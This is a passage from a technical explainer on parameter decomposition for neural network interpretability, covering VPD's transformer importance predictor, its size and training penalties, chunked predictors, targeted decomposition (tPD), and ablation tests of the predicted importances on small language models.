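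Christensen and Smith also did not measure robustness to *adversarial masking*, which uses gradient ascent to find the permitted masks that damage the output most. Random masks can miss rare combinations that break the model, so importances that pass tests with random masks may still be wrong.

### Vector, shared and global MLPs

Goodfire's researchers tried several other predictors before settling on a transformer. Bushnaq and colleagues credit three of them to Oliver Clive-Griffin: the vector gate MLP, the shared MLP and the global shared MLP. A proposed change to Goodfire's public code, *Feature/global ci fn* (danbraunai-goodfire, 2026), lists the first two as "layerwise" designs and adds the third.

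The GPT-2 experiment uses the vector MLP. Judging by its name and its place among the layerwise designs, the shared MLP is a single network per weight matrix that scores all of that matrix's subcomponents together. The global shared MLP joins the activations from all layers into one vector, passes it through one MLP and splits the output into importances for each layer.

The last column of the table gives the size each predictor would have for the 67-million-parameter language model of Bushnaq and colleagues. The calculation assumes one hidden layer, with 16 neurons in each separate MLP and 1,000 in each shared one. These neuron counts are illustrative and are not Goodfire's settings.

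| Predictor | Activations it reads | Number of MLPs | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar MLP | the subcomponent's own inner activation | 38,912 | 1.9 million |
| Vector MLP | the vector entering its matrix | 38,912 | at least 479 million |
| Shared MLP | the vector entering its matrix | 24 | 67 million |
| Global shared MLP | the vectors entering all 24 matrices | 1 | 67 million |

Separate vector MLPs would be about seven times the size of the target model, because each one has to learn separately to read the same 768 or more numbers. Sharing MLPs among subcomponents removes this repetition. The two shared designs are equal in size, but the global MLP scores all 38,912 subcomponents through the same 1,000 neurons, whereas the 24 layerwise MLPs have 24,000 neurons in total.

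A vector MLP can distinguish the two pentagon inputs that a scalar MLP must score equally, because their vectors point in different directions. It can also handle the ReLU(h₁ − h₂) case if both subcomponents belong to the same matrix, since h₁ and h₂ then come from the same vector. If they belong to different matrices, or if a backup is in another layer, the predictor needs the global input.

None of these MLPs mixes information between tokens. Even the global shared MLP, which reads every layer, receives the same activations at B whether or not a second A appears later in the text. The transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues eventually chose reads all layers and all tokens together.

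## One transformer that scores every subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) in a 2026 paper. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and random masks, adds adversarial masks, and replaces SPD's thousands of small MLPs with one transformer that scores every subcomponent at every token position.

### The target model and its subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own target model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a large public text dataset. Each layer has six weight matrices to decompose, four in the attention block and two in the MLP.

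| Matrix | Size | Subcomponents per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 768 × 768 | 512 |
| Key | 768 × 768 | 512 |
| Value | 768 × 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention output | 768 × 768 | 1,024 |
| MLP up-projection | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 |
| MLP down-projection | 3,072 × 768 | 3,584 |

This gives 9,728 subcomponents per layer and 38,912 in all. The 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights. Nearly all the other 39 million are in the embedding matrix, which converts tokens to vectors and back. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose that matrix.

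A 768 × 768 matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so 512 subcomponents may be too few to rebuild a query or key matrix exactly. VPD therefore adds one more component per matrix for whatever is left over:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ).

With Δ included, the components always add up to the original weights. Δ can have any rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. VPD discourages this by penalising Δ's size and fixing its importance at 0, which lets the masks remove any part of it.

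### One position through the predictor

For a single token in a 512-token text, the predictor works as follows:

1. Run the target model on the whole text and record the vector that enters each of the 24 matrices at this position. Twenty of these vectors have 768 numbers, and the four that enter the down-projections have 3,072.
2. Divide each vector by its root mean square, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13).
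3. Join the vectors into one list of 27,648 numbers.
4. Multiply the list by a learned matrix to compress it to 2,048 numbers.
5. Pass the result through eight transformer layers. Each has 16 attention heads and an MLP with 8,192 hidden neurons.
6. Multiply by another learned matrix to get 38,912 outputs, one for each subcomponent.
7. Replace outputs below 0 with 0 and outputs above 1 with 1.

In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues suggested letting each predictor read the inner activations of all subcomponents. The transformer instead reads the target model's activations. One advantage is that these stay the same for a given text, because the target model's weights are fixed, whereas the inner activations change as the subcomponents train. The disadvantage is that the predictor has no direct information about the subcomponents. It has to learn from the loss which subcomponent each of its outputs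 scores, so it works only for the decomposition it trained with.

The normalisation in step 2 prevents matrices with large inputs from dominating the list, but it discards the length of each vector. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) become identical. Losing the length matters little for the query, key, value and up-projection matrices, because the target model already normalises their inputs. For the other two kinds of matrix, the predictor has to infer the length from elsewhere.

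The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same vector, so 6,144 of the 27,648 numbers in the list are copies.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a related method, ASPD, whose shared predictor reads only the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The stated reason is that training on the vector entering a matrix can produce less varied and less interpretable components, as happened in one test on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. This concern applies less to VPD's predictor, because 16 of its 24 input vectors are normalised copies of the residual stream at eight depths.

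For outputs below 0, the clamp in step 7 passes on a hundredth of the gradient from the reconstruction losses, as SPD's leaky sigmoid did, but only when this would raise the output. Without that restriction, an output already below 0 could keep falling and would take longer and longer to recover if the subcomponent later turned out to matter.

### Attention in both directions

The predictor's attention runs in both directions, although the target model reads only from left to right. Bushnaq and colleagues don't say why, but the reason probably lies in how ablation works in the target model.

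Ablating a subcomponent at one position can change the output at every later position that attends to it. In a 512-token text, a value subcomponent at position 10 can affect 503 outputs, and it is important if any of them depends on it. A predictor that read from left to right would have to score that subcomponent without access to the next 502 tokens, which affect whether it is important. Like SPD's scalar MLPs, it would tend to give a high score to anything that might matter. Christensen and Smith added their small attention layer for a similar reason, and the VPD predictor applies the idea to all layers at once.

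Because the predictor reads ahead, adding a sentence to the end of a text can change the importances at earlier tokens, even though the target model's activations there stay the same. Someone who follows a model as it writes therefore has to rerun the predictor on the whole text after each new token. The scores may also be less reliable on prompts of only a few words, because the predictor always had 512 tokens to look at during training. A left-to-right predictor would get practice with short contexts at the start of every training text.

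The predictor also has access to the answer. It reads the vectors entering the last layer's matrices, which largely determine the target model's output, and at every position but the last it has access to the actual next token. GraphMask's predictor had no access to later layers, which helped prevent hindsight bias. VPD has to rely on the varied masks instead, and these remove only part of the bias, as in the edge-counting task.

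### Eight times the size of the target model

The number of weights in the predictor follows from its dimensions.

| Part of the predictor | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input projection | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Attention, eight layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 134 million |
| MLPs, eight layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268 million |
| Output head | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
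| Total | | 539 million |

The predictor is about eight times the size of the target model and 19 times the size of the matrices it helps to decompose. The subcomponents add another 121 million trainable parameters.

Optimising a mask for one text takes hundreds of times as much compute as scoring the text with the trained predictor. The compute for a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so scoring one text takes about as much as nine forward passes of the target model: one to record the activations and eight for the predictor. Optimising a mask with 2,000 steps takes at least 6,000, because each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

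The predictor is eight times larger than the target model and trained on a quarter as many tokens (13 billion versus 52 billion), so training it took about twice as much compute as training the target model. This estimate covers only the predictor's own forward and backward passes and leaves out the masked runs of the target model.

For the same compute, a researcher could have optimised masks directly for about 100,000 texts, or fewer, because a masked pass takes more compute than an ordinary one. Someone who already has the subcomponents and wants to explain a thousand texts would therefore use less compute by optimising masks directly. But VPD's training run needed importances for 25.6 million texts, over 250 times the break-even point. At that scale, amortisation takes far less compute than direct optimisation, though still more than training the model being explained.

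Bushnaq and colleagues usually make the predictor between half and twice as deep as the target model, though they have investigated depth less than some other settings. They recommend making its internal vectors wider than the target's, because these vectors have to hold information from all of the target's layers. Here the predictor's vectors have a width of 2,048 and the target's have a width of 768. The hidden layers of the predictor's MLPs are about four times as wide as its internal vectors.

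This predictor has eight layers for a four-layer target, which is at the deep end of the range Bushnaq and colleagues recommend. A two-layer version, at the shallow end, would still have 237 million weights, three and a half times as many as the target model. They also expect larger target models to need larger predictors.

### Training the predictor and the subcomponents together

The first 400 training steps adjust only the subcomponents, so that they add up to roughly the right weights. The predictor and the subcomponents then train together for 400,000 steps of 64 texts each. The predictor computes about 1.3 billion importances at each step.

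| Loss term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | change in the output under the most damaging permitted masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | change in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | sum of all importances, each to the power p | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | extra penalty on subcomponents that are often important | 0.0001 |
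| Size of Δ | mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The last weight looks extreme because it multiplies a tiny quantity. At the end of training, the mean squared difference was 0.0000024, so this term contributed 24.0 of the total loss of 24.62. The total is therefore almost useless for judging how good the importances are, and a researcher has to look at the separate terms.

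As with SPD, training could produce a predictor and subcomponents that fit each other but have nothing to do with the target model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training creates a separate component for every text, which produces the right output on that text and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Another component, always scored 0, would make the components sum to the original weights. With all unimportant components fully removed, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the decomposition would only be a lookup table of the training data. Partial masks exclude this solution for the same reason that they exclude the spurious pentagon split.

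According to Goodfire, the network predicts the minimum number of subcomponents needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a prompt. The training loss trades accuracy against the number of subcomponents, so this minimum depends on the weights of the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues list the minimality weight among the settings that need the most tuning. The decomposition collapses and reconstruction is poor if this weight is too high, and too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too low.

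### Annealing the exponent

The minimality penalty is meant to lower L0, the number of non-zero importances. L0 has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses g to the power p, which gets closer to a count as p approaches 0. SPD had been easier to train at p = 2. VPD starts there and lowers p linearly to 0.4 over the whole run, which is called *p-annealing*. The table shows how strongly the penalty pushes an importance down (its slope, p × gᵖ⁻¹) at different stages.

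| Importance g | Start, p = 2 | Step 250,000, p = 1 | End, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

At first the penalty mostly lowers large importances and barely affects small ones, so a subcomponent that the untrained predictor has wrongly scored near 0 can recover easily. By the end the penalty acts most strongly on the smallest importances and pushes them to 0 unless the output depends on them. This should prevent the problem seen in SPD's three-layer toy model, where p = 2 left many importances slightly above 0.

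Because of the annealing, L0 starts high and falls throughout training. Bushnaq and colleagues advise against judging a run by its early L0 and recommend the minimality loss as a better guide to the final L0.

### The frequency penalty

Some rank-one subcomponents in earlier decompositions seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the inner activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The minimality penalty does not favour splitting such a subcomponent in two, because the sum of the importances stays the same. If computation A is needed at 100 positions and computation B at 100 others, a combined subcomponent is important 200 times, and two separate ones are important 100 times each.

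VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Let s be the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all positions in a batch. The penalty is proportional to

s × log₂(1 + s).

This is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, for the combined subcomponent and 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, for the separate pair. Splitting now lowers the loss, as long as the two computations rarely occur at the same position.

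Together, the two penalties increase the loss each time a subcomponent is used, and this increase grows with how often the subcomponent is already important. The next table gives the increase before the penalties are averaged over the positions in a batch, for importances of exactly 0 or 1 and a batch of 32,768 positions. One more use therefore adds the listed value divided by 32,768 to the total loss.

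| Positions where the subcomponent is already important | Price of one more |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0005 |
| 328 (1%) | 0.0012 |
| 16,384 (half) | 0.0017 |

So a rare subcomponent doesn't have to improve the output as much as a common one to be worth keeping. The penalty for each use also depends on the batch size, because s is a sum over the batch. Doubling the batch doubles s and adds almost 1 to the logarithm, which raises the penalty for every use relative to the penalty for errors in the output. A researcher who changes the batch size may therefore have to retune the penalties.

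Bushnaq and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the logarithm. If each subcomponent is written down with limited precision, its rounding errors do harm wherever it is important. Keeping the total harm below a fixed limit therefore takes more precision for subcomponents that are used more often, and the number of bits required grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. The argument assumes that a given error does about the same harm in every subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

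### About 205 active subcomponents per token

Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent *alive* if its average importance is above one in a million. At the end of training, only about a quarter of the 38,912 subcomponents were still alive. L0 in the table is an average per token position.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | L0 | L0 as a share of those alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
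| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

An average of 205 subcomponents over 24 matrices is fewer than nine per matrix, while the matrices have ranks of up to 768. The 205 subcomponents contain between 1.1% and 2.8% as many numbers as the original matrices, depending on how many belong to the MLPs, whose subcomponents are larger. L0 counts an importance of 0.01 the same as an importance of 1, so fewer than 205 probably matter a lot.

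The second layer has unusually few live subcomponents, at 848. It may do less than the other layers, but we can't rule out from the table that training pushed some useful subcomponents to 0 and spread their work over other layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with more subcomponents than necessary, ideally up to about twice the true number. In their own run, they started with almost four times as many as survived, and more than eleven times as many in the second layer. They say the results are not very sensitive to this setting. To count the survivors, they plot the average importances on a logarithmic scale and look for the sharp drop that usually separates live subcomponents from dead ones. Counting how often a subcomponent has any importance at all works less well, because there are often many tiny, meaningless values.

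In an online discussion, a reader objected that the method depends on most subcomponents being unnecessary at most tokens, while the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be in use much of the time. A member of Bushnaq's team replied that VPD does find frequently used subcomponents. For example, attention to the previous token relies on one query and one key subcomponent that are important at almost every position. The team member conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if they were all in use at every position of every text.

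Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one circuits, each needed at a random half of all positions. If each subcomponent holds one circuit, an average of one subcomponent is active per position. If both subcomponents contain a mixture, both must be active whenever either circuit is needed, which is at 75% of positions, so the average is 1.5. The penalty is therefore lower for the correct split. If both circuits are needed everywhere, the average is 2 in either case, so the penalty is the same for the correct split and the mixture. The author thinks that circuits used often but not constantly are separable in principle, but that it remains an open question whether the optimisation can separate them in practice.

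### A variable cut-off

Bushnaq and colleagues consider their predictor a "relatively simple architecture" for scoring every subcomponent at every position, and suspect that more sophisticated designs would be more accurate. They say better predictors are one thing that could help VPD scale to larger models.

They also propose to change what the network predicts. Currently, the network scores most subcomponents as either important or unimportant, but their real effects vary continuously, and the cutoff depends on the penalty weight used in training. A researcher who wants a shorter or more detailed explanation has to retrain with a different weight or use the fractional importances, which were not trained for this purpose.

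The new predictor would output a *cut-off scale* for each subcomponent, the point at which the subcomponent drops out as the researcher accepts more error for a shorter explanation. As a rough illustration, in SPD's single-subcomponent example, a subcomponent with effect w gets an importance of 0 once the penalty weight β reaches w²/1.5.

| Effect on the output, w | Penalty weight at which it drops out |
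|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 |
| 0.05 | 0.0017 |

Given these numbers, a researcher could choose β after training. A value of 0.003 would keep the top two subcomponents, and 0.01 would keep only the first. The same decomposition could then provide both a short summary and a full account of a forward pass.

The proposal assumes that subcomponents drop out in a fixed order and never return. This assumption may fail when subcomponents can replace each other. Suppose an output has six aspects, and each needs at least one subcomponent that supports it. Subcomponent A supports aspects 1 to 3, B supports 4 to 6, and C supports 2 to 5. The best explanation with two subcomponents is A and B, which cover all six aspects. The best with one is C, which covers four. No single cut-off for C can describe this, because C is left out of the longer explanation but returns in the shorter one.

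## Chunked predictors and targeted decomposition

A predictor eight times the size of its target model is practical when the target has 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger targets to need larger predictors, so the compute needed to scale up depends on how fast the predictor has to grow. The target's dimensions partly determine that growth.

### How the predictor grows with its target

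In a target of width d, five of the six matrices in a layer take in d numbers and the MLP down-projection takes in 4d, which makes 9d per layer. The predictor also needs one output per subcomponent. The four-layer target had 9,728 subcomponents per layer, or about 12.7d. For a target with n layers and a predictor of width w, the number of weights is therefore

- 9d × n × w in the input layer
- 12.7d × n × w in the output layer
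- 12w² in each transformer layer between them.

The next table shows what happens to the two ends of the predictor if w stays the same.

| Change to the target | Input layer | Output layer | Matrices to decompose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the width | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Twice the depth | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Twice as many subcomponents per matrix | unchanged | × 2 | unchanged |

The first row holds if a matrix twice as wide needs twice as many subcomponents. If the number of mechanisms instead grows with the number of weights, the output layer quadruples.

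On these figures, a predictor of fixed width gets smaller relative to the target as the target gets wider. But the predictor's width, w, probably has to grow too, because its internal vectors hold information from all of the target's layers. If w grows in proportion to the target's width, and the predictor's depth in proportion to the target's depth, the predictor stays at about 19 times the size of the target's matrices. A target with 32 layers of width 4,096 has about 6.4 billion weights in its matrices, so its predictor would have about 123 billion.

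The growth is much steeper if w also has to increase with the number of layers. Going from four layers to twelve at the same target width would then triple both the predictor's width, to 6,144, and its depth, to 24. The predictor would have 12.1 billion weights, 142 times as many as the matrices. Both rules are guesses, and only experiments on larger targets can show which is closer.

Dropping the duplicate inputs and the outputs for dead subcomponents would remove only about 72 million of the existing predictor's 539 million weights, or 13%. Three quarters of the weights are in the transformer layers, where their number grows with the square of w.

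### Four narrow predictors in place of one

Because a transformer's weight count grows roughly with the square of its width, several narrow transformers can have far fewer weights than one wide one. A *chunked* or partitioned predictor divides the target's matrices into groups and gives each group its own smaller transformer. SPD's predictors are an extreme case, with a separate MLP for every subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues used one undivided transformer for their language model, so the following example is hypothetical. Its sizes are calculated, and it provides no evidence about accuracy.

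Take four predictors of width 512 and depth eight, each of which reads and scores one layer of the four-layer target.

| Part | One chunk | Four chunks | Single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 3.5 million | 14 million | 57 million |
| Transformer layers | 25 million | 101 million | 403 million |
| Output layer | 5 million | 20 million | 80 million |
| Total | 34 million | 135 million | 539 million |

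Chunking shrinks every part of the predictor to a quarter of its original size. The transformer layers shrink because 4 × 512² is a quarter of 2,048². The input and output layers shrink because each of the four chunks connects only a quarter of the inputs and outputs to a quarter of the width.

So the saving comes from making the networks narrow, and a width of 512 may be too narrow. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend a predictor wider than its target, and the target here has a width of 768. Four chunks of width 1,024 would follow that advice, but they would have 471 million weights in total, only 13% fewer than the single predictor.

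Dividing the text instead of the matrices would save almost nothing. The number of weights would stay the same, and comparisons between tokens take only about 3% of the single predictor's compute at 512 tokens. Splitting the text could also separate the two halves of a repeated pattern, and a predictor needs to read both together to score an induction head.

### What a chunk loses without the later layers

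In principle, a chunk that reads only the first layer has nearly all the information it needs if its attention covers the whole text, because what enters the target's first layer determines all its later activations. But the chunk would have to compute what the three later layers do with each subcomponent's output. Those layers have 21 million weights in their matrices, and the whole chunk has 34 million. The single predictor doesn't need this computation because it reads the later activations directly.

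Suppose a first-layer subcomponent marks "bank" as a possible river bank, and the third layer uses the mark in one text out of ten. A predictor that reads the third layer can output 1 for those texts and 0 for the rest. If a first-layer chunk can't tell the two groups of texts apart, the best single score it can give them all is about 0.955, by the formula for SPD's toy case. The subcomponent then counts as active ten times as often as it should. With 20 such subcomponents at every position, the first layer's average L0 would rise by 18, from 44.6 to about 63.

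A chunk for the last layer loses less, since the target computes only the output after it. It can still have trouble with backups in other layers, as SPD's MLPs can. If the main subcomponent is in the second layer and its backup is in the fourth, the fourth-layer chunk has to recognise the texts where the main one is inactive, which it often can because the residual stream carries the second layer's output to the fourth. The reverse is harder, because the second-layer chunk would have to predict what happens two layers later.

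Training each chunk separately, with all other layers intact, would be worse, because the main subcomponent and its backup would both get a score of 0. So even chunks that exchange no information need a reconstruction loss that masks several layers at once.

Letting each chunk read all 24 vectors but score only one layer would avoid most of the trouble with later layers. In the example, this raises the total from 135 million weights to 177 million, still a third of the single predictor's total. However, each chunk would have to compress 27,648 numbers into 512, whereas the single predictor compresses them into 2,048. This division looks like the better of the two to try first.

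### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Chunks make the predictor smaller, but it still has to score every subcomponent on every kind of text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces this task with targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which looks only for the subcomponents that a chosen set of inputs uses. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. Sharkey also co-authored the SPD and VPD papers.

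Running an ordinary decomposition on the chosen inputs alone leaves most of each subcomponent undetermined, because the data are narrow. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* took this approach in its GPT-2 experiment, which used two sentences about athletes. If every activation in the chosen data is a multiple of (1, 0), then a subcomponent that reads (1, 0) and one that reads (1, 7) behave identically during training. On an activation of (0, 1), however, their inner activations are 0 and 7. Ablating the wrong one can therefore damage the model's performance on other text in unpredictable ways.

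tPD adds a second stream of data, drawn from the text on which the target model originally trained. It writes each matrix as

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + … + m_C U_C V_Cᵀ + m_Δ Δ,

where Δ is the same leftover component as in VPD. VPD penalises its size, but in tPD it may be as large as necessary, so it serves as a catch-all for everything that the chosen inputs don't use.

| | Chosen inputs | Other text |
|---|---|---|
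| Mask on the catch-all | anywhere from 0 to 1 | always 1 |
| Masks on the subcomponents | between the importance and 1 | between the importance and 1 |
| How training picks the masks | adversarially, and also at random | at random |
| Weight of the minimality penalty | normal | doubled |

Suppose the toy matrix is made of A (the fact about Paris), B (the fact about the sky) and C (grammar), and the chosen inputs are prompts about France. Training may remove the catch-all on those prompts, so A and C have to become subcomponents. B could become one too, but it would then need an importance of 1 on every text about the sky and incur the penalty each time, whereas leaving it in the catch-all incurs no penalty. The second stream also discourages A from reading anything that occurs in unrelated text, because a subcomponent that interferes there needs a high importance.

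In a toy model with 100 features, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three features and recovered exactly three mechanisms in the input matrix. The decomposition had only five subcomponents available, whereas a full one needs at least 100, and training converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

### A smaller predictor

The predictor can also be smaller when it has fewer subcomponents to score. For the smallest tasks, with one or two prompts of three tokens, Vigouroux and Sharkey used a global shared MLP with 512 hidden neurons. Their largest task was to extract everything that the four-layer language model of Bushnaq and colleagues uses to predict CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. For this they used a shared transformer with two layers, a width of 1,024 and 6,584 outputs.

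If this transformer has the same 27,648 inputs as the VPD predictor, it has about 52 million weights, a tenth as many as the VPD predictor and fewer than the target model. More than half of them, 28 million, are in the input layer. Choosing narrower data reduces the number of outputs, but the predictor still needs input from every layer of the target, so the input layer will make up a growing share of its weights as target models get larger. Dividing the matrices by layer does shrink the input layer, so the two approaches could complement each other.

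### The CSS-only model

The CSS run took 50,000 steps, each with 64 sequences of CSS and 64 of general text. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that it used about 7% of the compute needed to decompose the whole model.

| | Full decomposition | CSS only |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents at the start | 38,912 | 6,584 |
| Alive at the end | 9,972 | 1,638 |
| L0 | 205.0 | 89.6 |

The KL divergence under adversarial masks was 0.45, which Vigouroux and Sharkey say matches or beats the full decomposition. But the published figures for the full decomposition are averages over general text, and CSS is probably more predictable, so the narrower data may account for some of the improvement.

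They then ran a model made of the 1,638 subcomponents without the catch-all. Its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested, including English and Python. On English it mostly predicted "the". Even 0.6 is not negligible, since it corresponds to giving a probability of 0.55 to a token the original model was certain of.

The CSS result is also not an independent check of the method. One training loss switched all the subcomponents on and the catch-all off, so training had already optimised for nearly the same test, although the test files came from a different collection of code. The collapse on other languages shows that the subcomponents aren't a general language model, but removing most of a model's weights would usually cause a collapse anyway.

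Removing CSS-specific subcomponents from the intact model gives better evidence. Vigouroux and Sharkey could not remove all 1,638, because many also matter for other text. They listed those that are often important on CSS but rarely on general text, and examined them by hand. One seems to help predict units such as "px" after a number. Another, in the last layer, is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time worsened the model's predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged. The examples are hand-picked, but they support the predictor's scores, which had rated these subcomponents as unimportant outside CSS.

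### Swapping two abbreviations

Python programmers usually import the libraries numpy and pandas under short names, with "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey ran tPD on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", in a twelve-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, and found 248 subcomponents. Ablating those specific to the two completions stopped the model from producing either one, while the divergence on general text stayed below 0.01. When they repeated the decomposition without the second data stream, ablating any subcomponent heavily damaged the model's output on other text. This is the clearest evidence that the catch-all and the extra data are necessary.

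Vigouroux and Sharkey also rewired the model by taking two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member specific to numpy and the other to pandas, and swapping the directions that the members of each pair write. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its other predictions barely changed on most text. They tried the swap only on these two pairs. Training does not reward subcomponents for surviving such a swap, so the result is stronger evidence that they are real parts of the model than a low reconstruction loss is. But Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that a fixed abbreviation after a fixed phrase is about the easiest knowledge to edit.

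### Merged, partial and missing mechanisms

On the same two prompts, tPD found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, whereas the full decomposition has 1,708 active. Much of the difference may come from tPD merging subcomponents that are active together. If two subcomponents always have inner activations of 2 and 3 on the chosen inputs, they contribute 2U₁ + 3U₂, and a single subcomponent can write that sum. Nothing in training favors separating them unless the data include cases where only one is active.

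Narrow data can also reveal only part of a mechanism. In a toy model with a two-dimensional identity matrix, choosing one feature recovered only a rank-one slice of the matrix, while choosing three recovered all of it. Researchers therefore have to choose inputs that cover the whole behaviour of interest, which is difficult before they know how the model produces it.

The most serious limit of tPD is that it can miss backup mechanisms. The minimality penalty favours keeping only one of two interchangeable mechanisms. In a full decomposition, the other may still appear as a separate subcomponent because the model needs it on other texts, but in tPD it becomes part of the catch-all. Someone who deletes a fact using the recovered subcomponents could therefore leave a working copy in the model.

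Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such copies by ablating each subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once in a model without the catch-all or any inactive subcomponents. If the ablation clearly harms only the reduced model, something in the full model is compensating. They first trained a small model to copy a token through two attention layers, either of which is enough on its own. The test showed that tPD had missed many of this model's attention subcomponents. In the twelve-layer model, the test found no hidden copies for the numpy and pandas prompts, but some signs of them for CSS. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, because it needs an ablation that is almost harmless in the full model and clearly harmful in the reduced one.

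## Testing the predictions by ablation

An importance is a prediction about ablation, so researchers can test it by ablating. At a typical token, VPD's predictor gives about 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents a score above 0. If the predictor is right about the others, removing any combination of them, fully or partly, should leave the output nearly unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their 67-million-parameter language model with several kinds of mask. Most made the model's predictions only slightly worse, but masks chosen to do as much damage as possible eventually made them worse than uniform guessing.

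### From importances to masks

Every test replaces the target model's 24 weight matrices with masked sums of subcomponents and then evaluates the modified model's predictions. The tests differ in how they set a subcomponent's mask from its importance.

| Test | Importance 0 | Importance 0.3 | Importance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Importances as masks | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Rounded, cut-off at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
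| Rounded, cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stochastic | random, 0 to 1 | random, 0.3 to 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial | worst found, 0 to 1 | worst found, 0.3 to 1 | 1 |

The unmasked test doesn't use the importances, and checks only whether the subcomponents can replace the original weights without Δ, the leftover component. Rounding the importances with a cut-off at 0.5 removes more than the predictions allow. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 gets a mask of 0, although its importance only allows masks down to 0.3. A bad result on the rounded test therefore does not necessarily mean the predictions are wrong.

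A pair of subcomponents that cancel each other out shows how much the tests differ in strength. Suppose A raises a token's logit by 1, B lowers it by 1, and the predictor wrongly scores both 0. The logit is the same whether both are kept or both are removed, so the first four tests detect no error. Random masks usually keep more of one than the other, which gives an average squared error of 1/6. Adversarial masks keep one and remove the other, which gives a squared error of 1.

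None of the tests can detect a score that is too high, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat the adversarial loss and L0 as the two most important measures of a decomposition and report them together.

### Small increases in loss

The next table gives the cross-entropy loss on validation text, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the actual next token. Every row except the first leaves out Δ.

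| Masks | Loss | Increase | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | | 100% |
| Unmasked | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Rounded, cut-off at 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Rounded, cut-off at 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Importances as masks | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
| Rounded, cut-off at 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The worst row raises the loss by 0.31, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 27%, compared with about 12% for random masks.

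Random masks do less damage than the importances themselves because they leave unimportant subcomponents at half strength on average instead of removing them completely.

In the three rounded rows, raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 removes every subcomponent with a score in that range and adds only 0.01 to the loss. Raising it further to 0.5 adds another 0.07. The average L0 of 205 could include many subcomponents with scores below 0.1. If so, the model would predict text almost as well with fewer subcomponents.

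### Pretraining compute recovered

The last column of the table makes the same results look much worse. It shows how far through training the target model was when its validation loss equalled the masked model's. The target model trained for 100,000 steps, so 8.0% means the masked model predicts text about as well as the target model did at step 8,000.

The percentages fall so quickly because a language model does most of its learning early in training. The target model's loss fell from 2.94 to 2.84 between about step 11,800 and step 26,900, but the next drop of 0.12 took another 55,500 steps. Near the end of the curve, even a tiny increase in loss therefore corresponds to a large share of the training run. Leaving out Δ raises the loss by 0.01, which is equivalent to losing 17.6% of the training compute.

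Both columns are accurate, but they measure different things. The loss better indicates how often the masked model's predictions will differ noticeably from the original's. Compute recovered is more sensitive to the rare and difficult knowledge a model learns late in training. An explanation that misses this knowledge may still look almost complete when judged by its loss.

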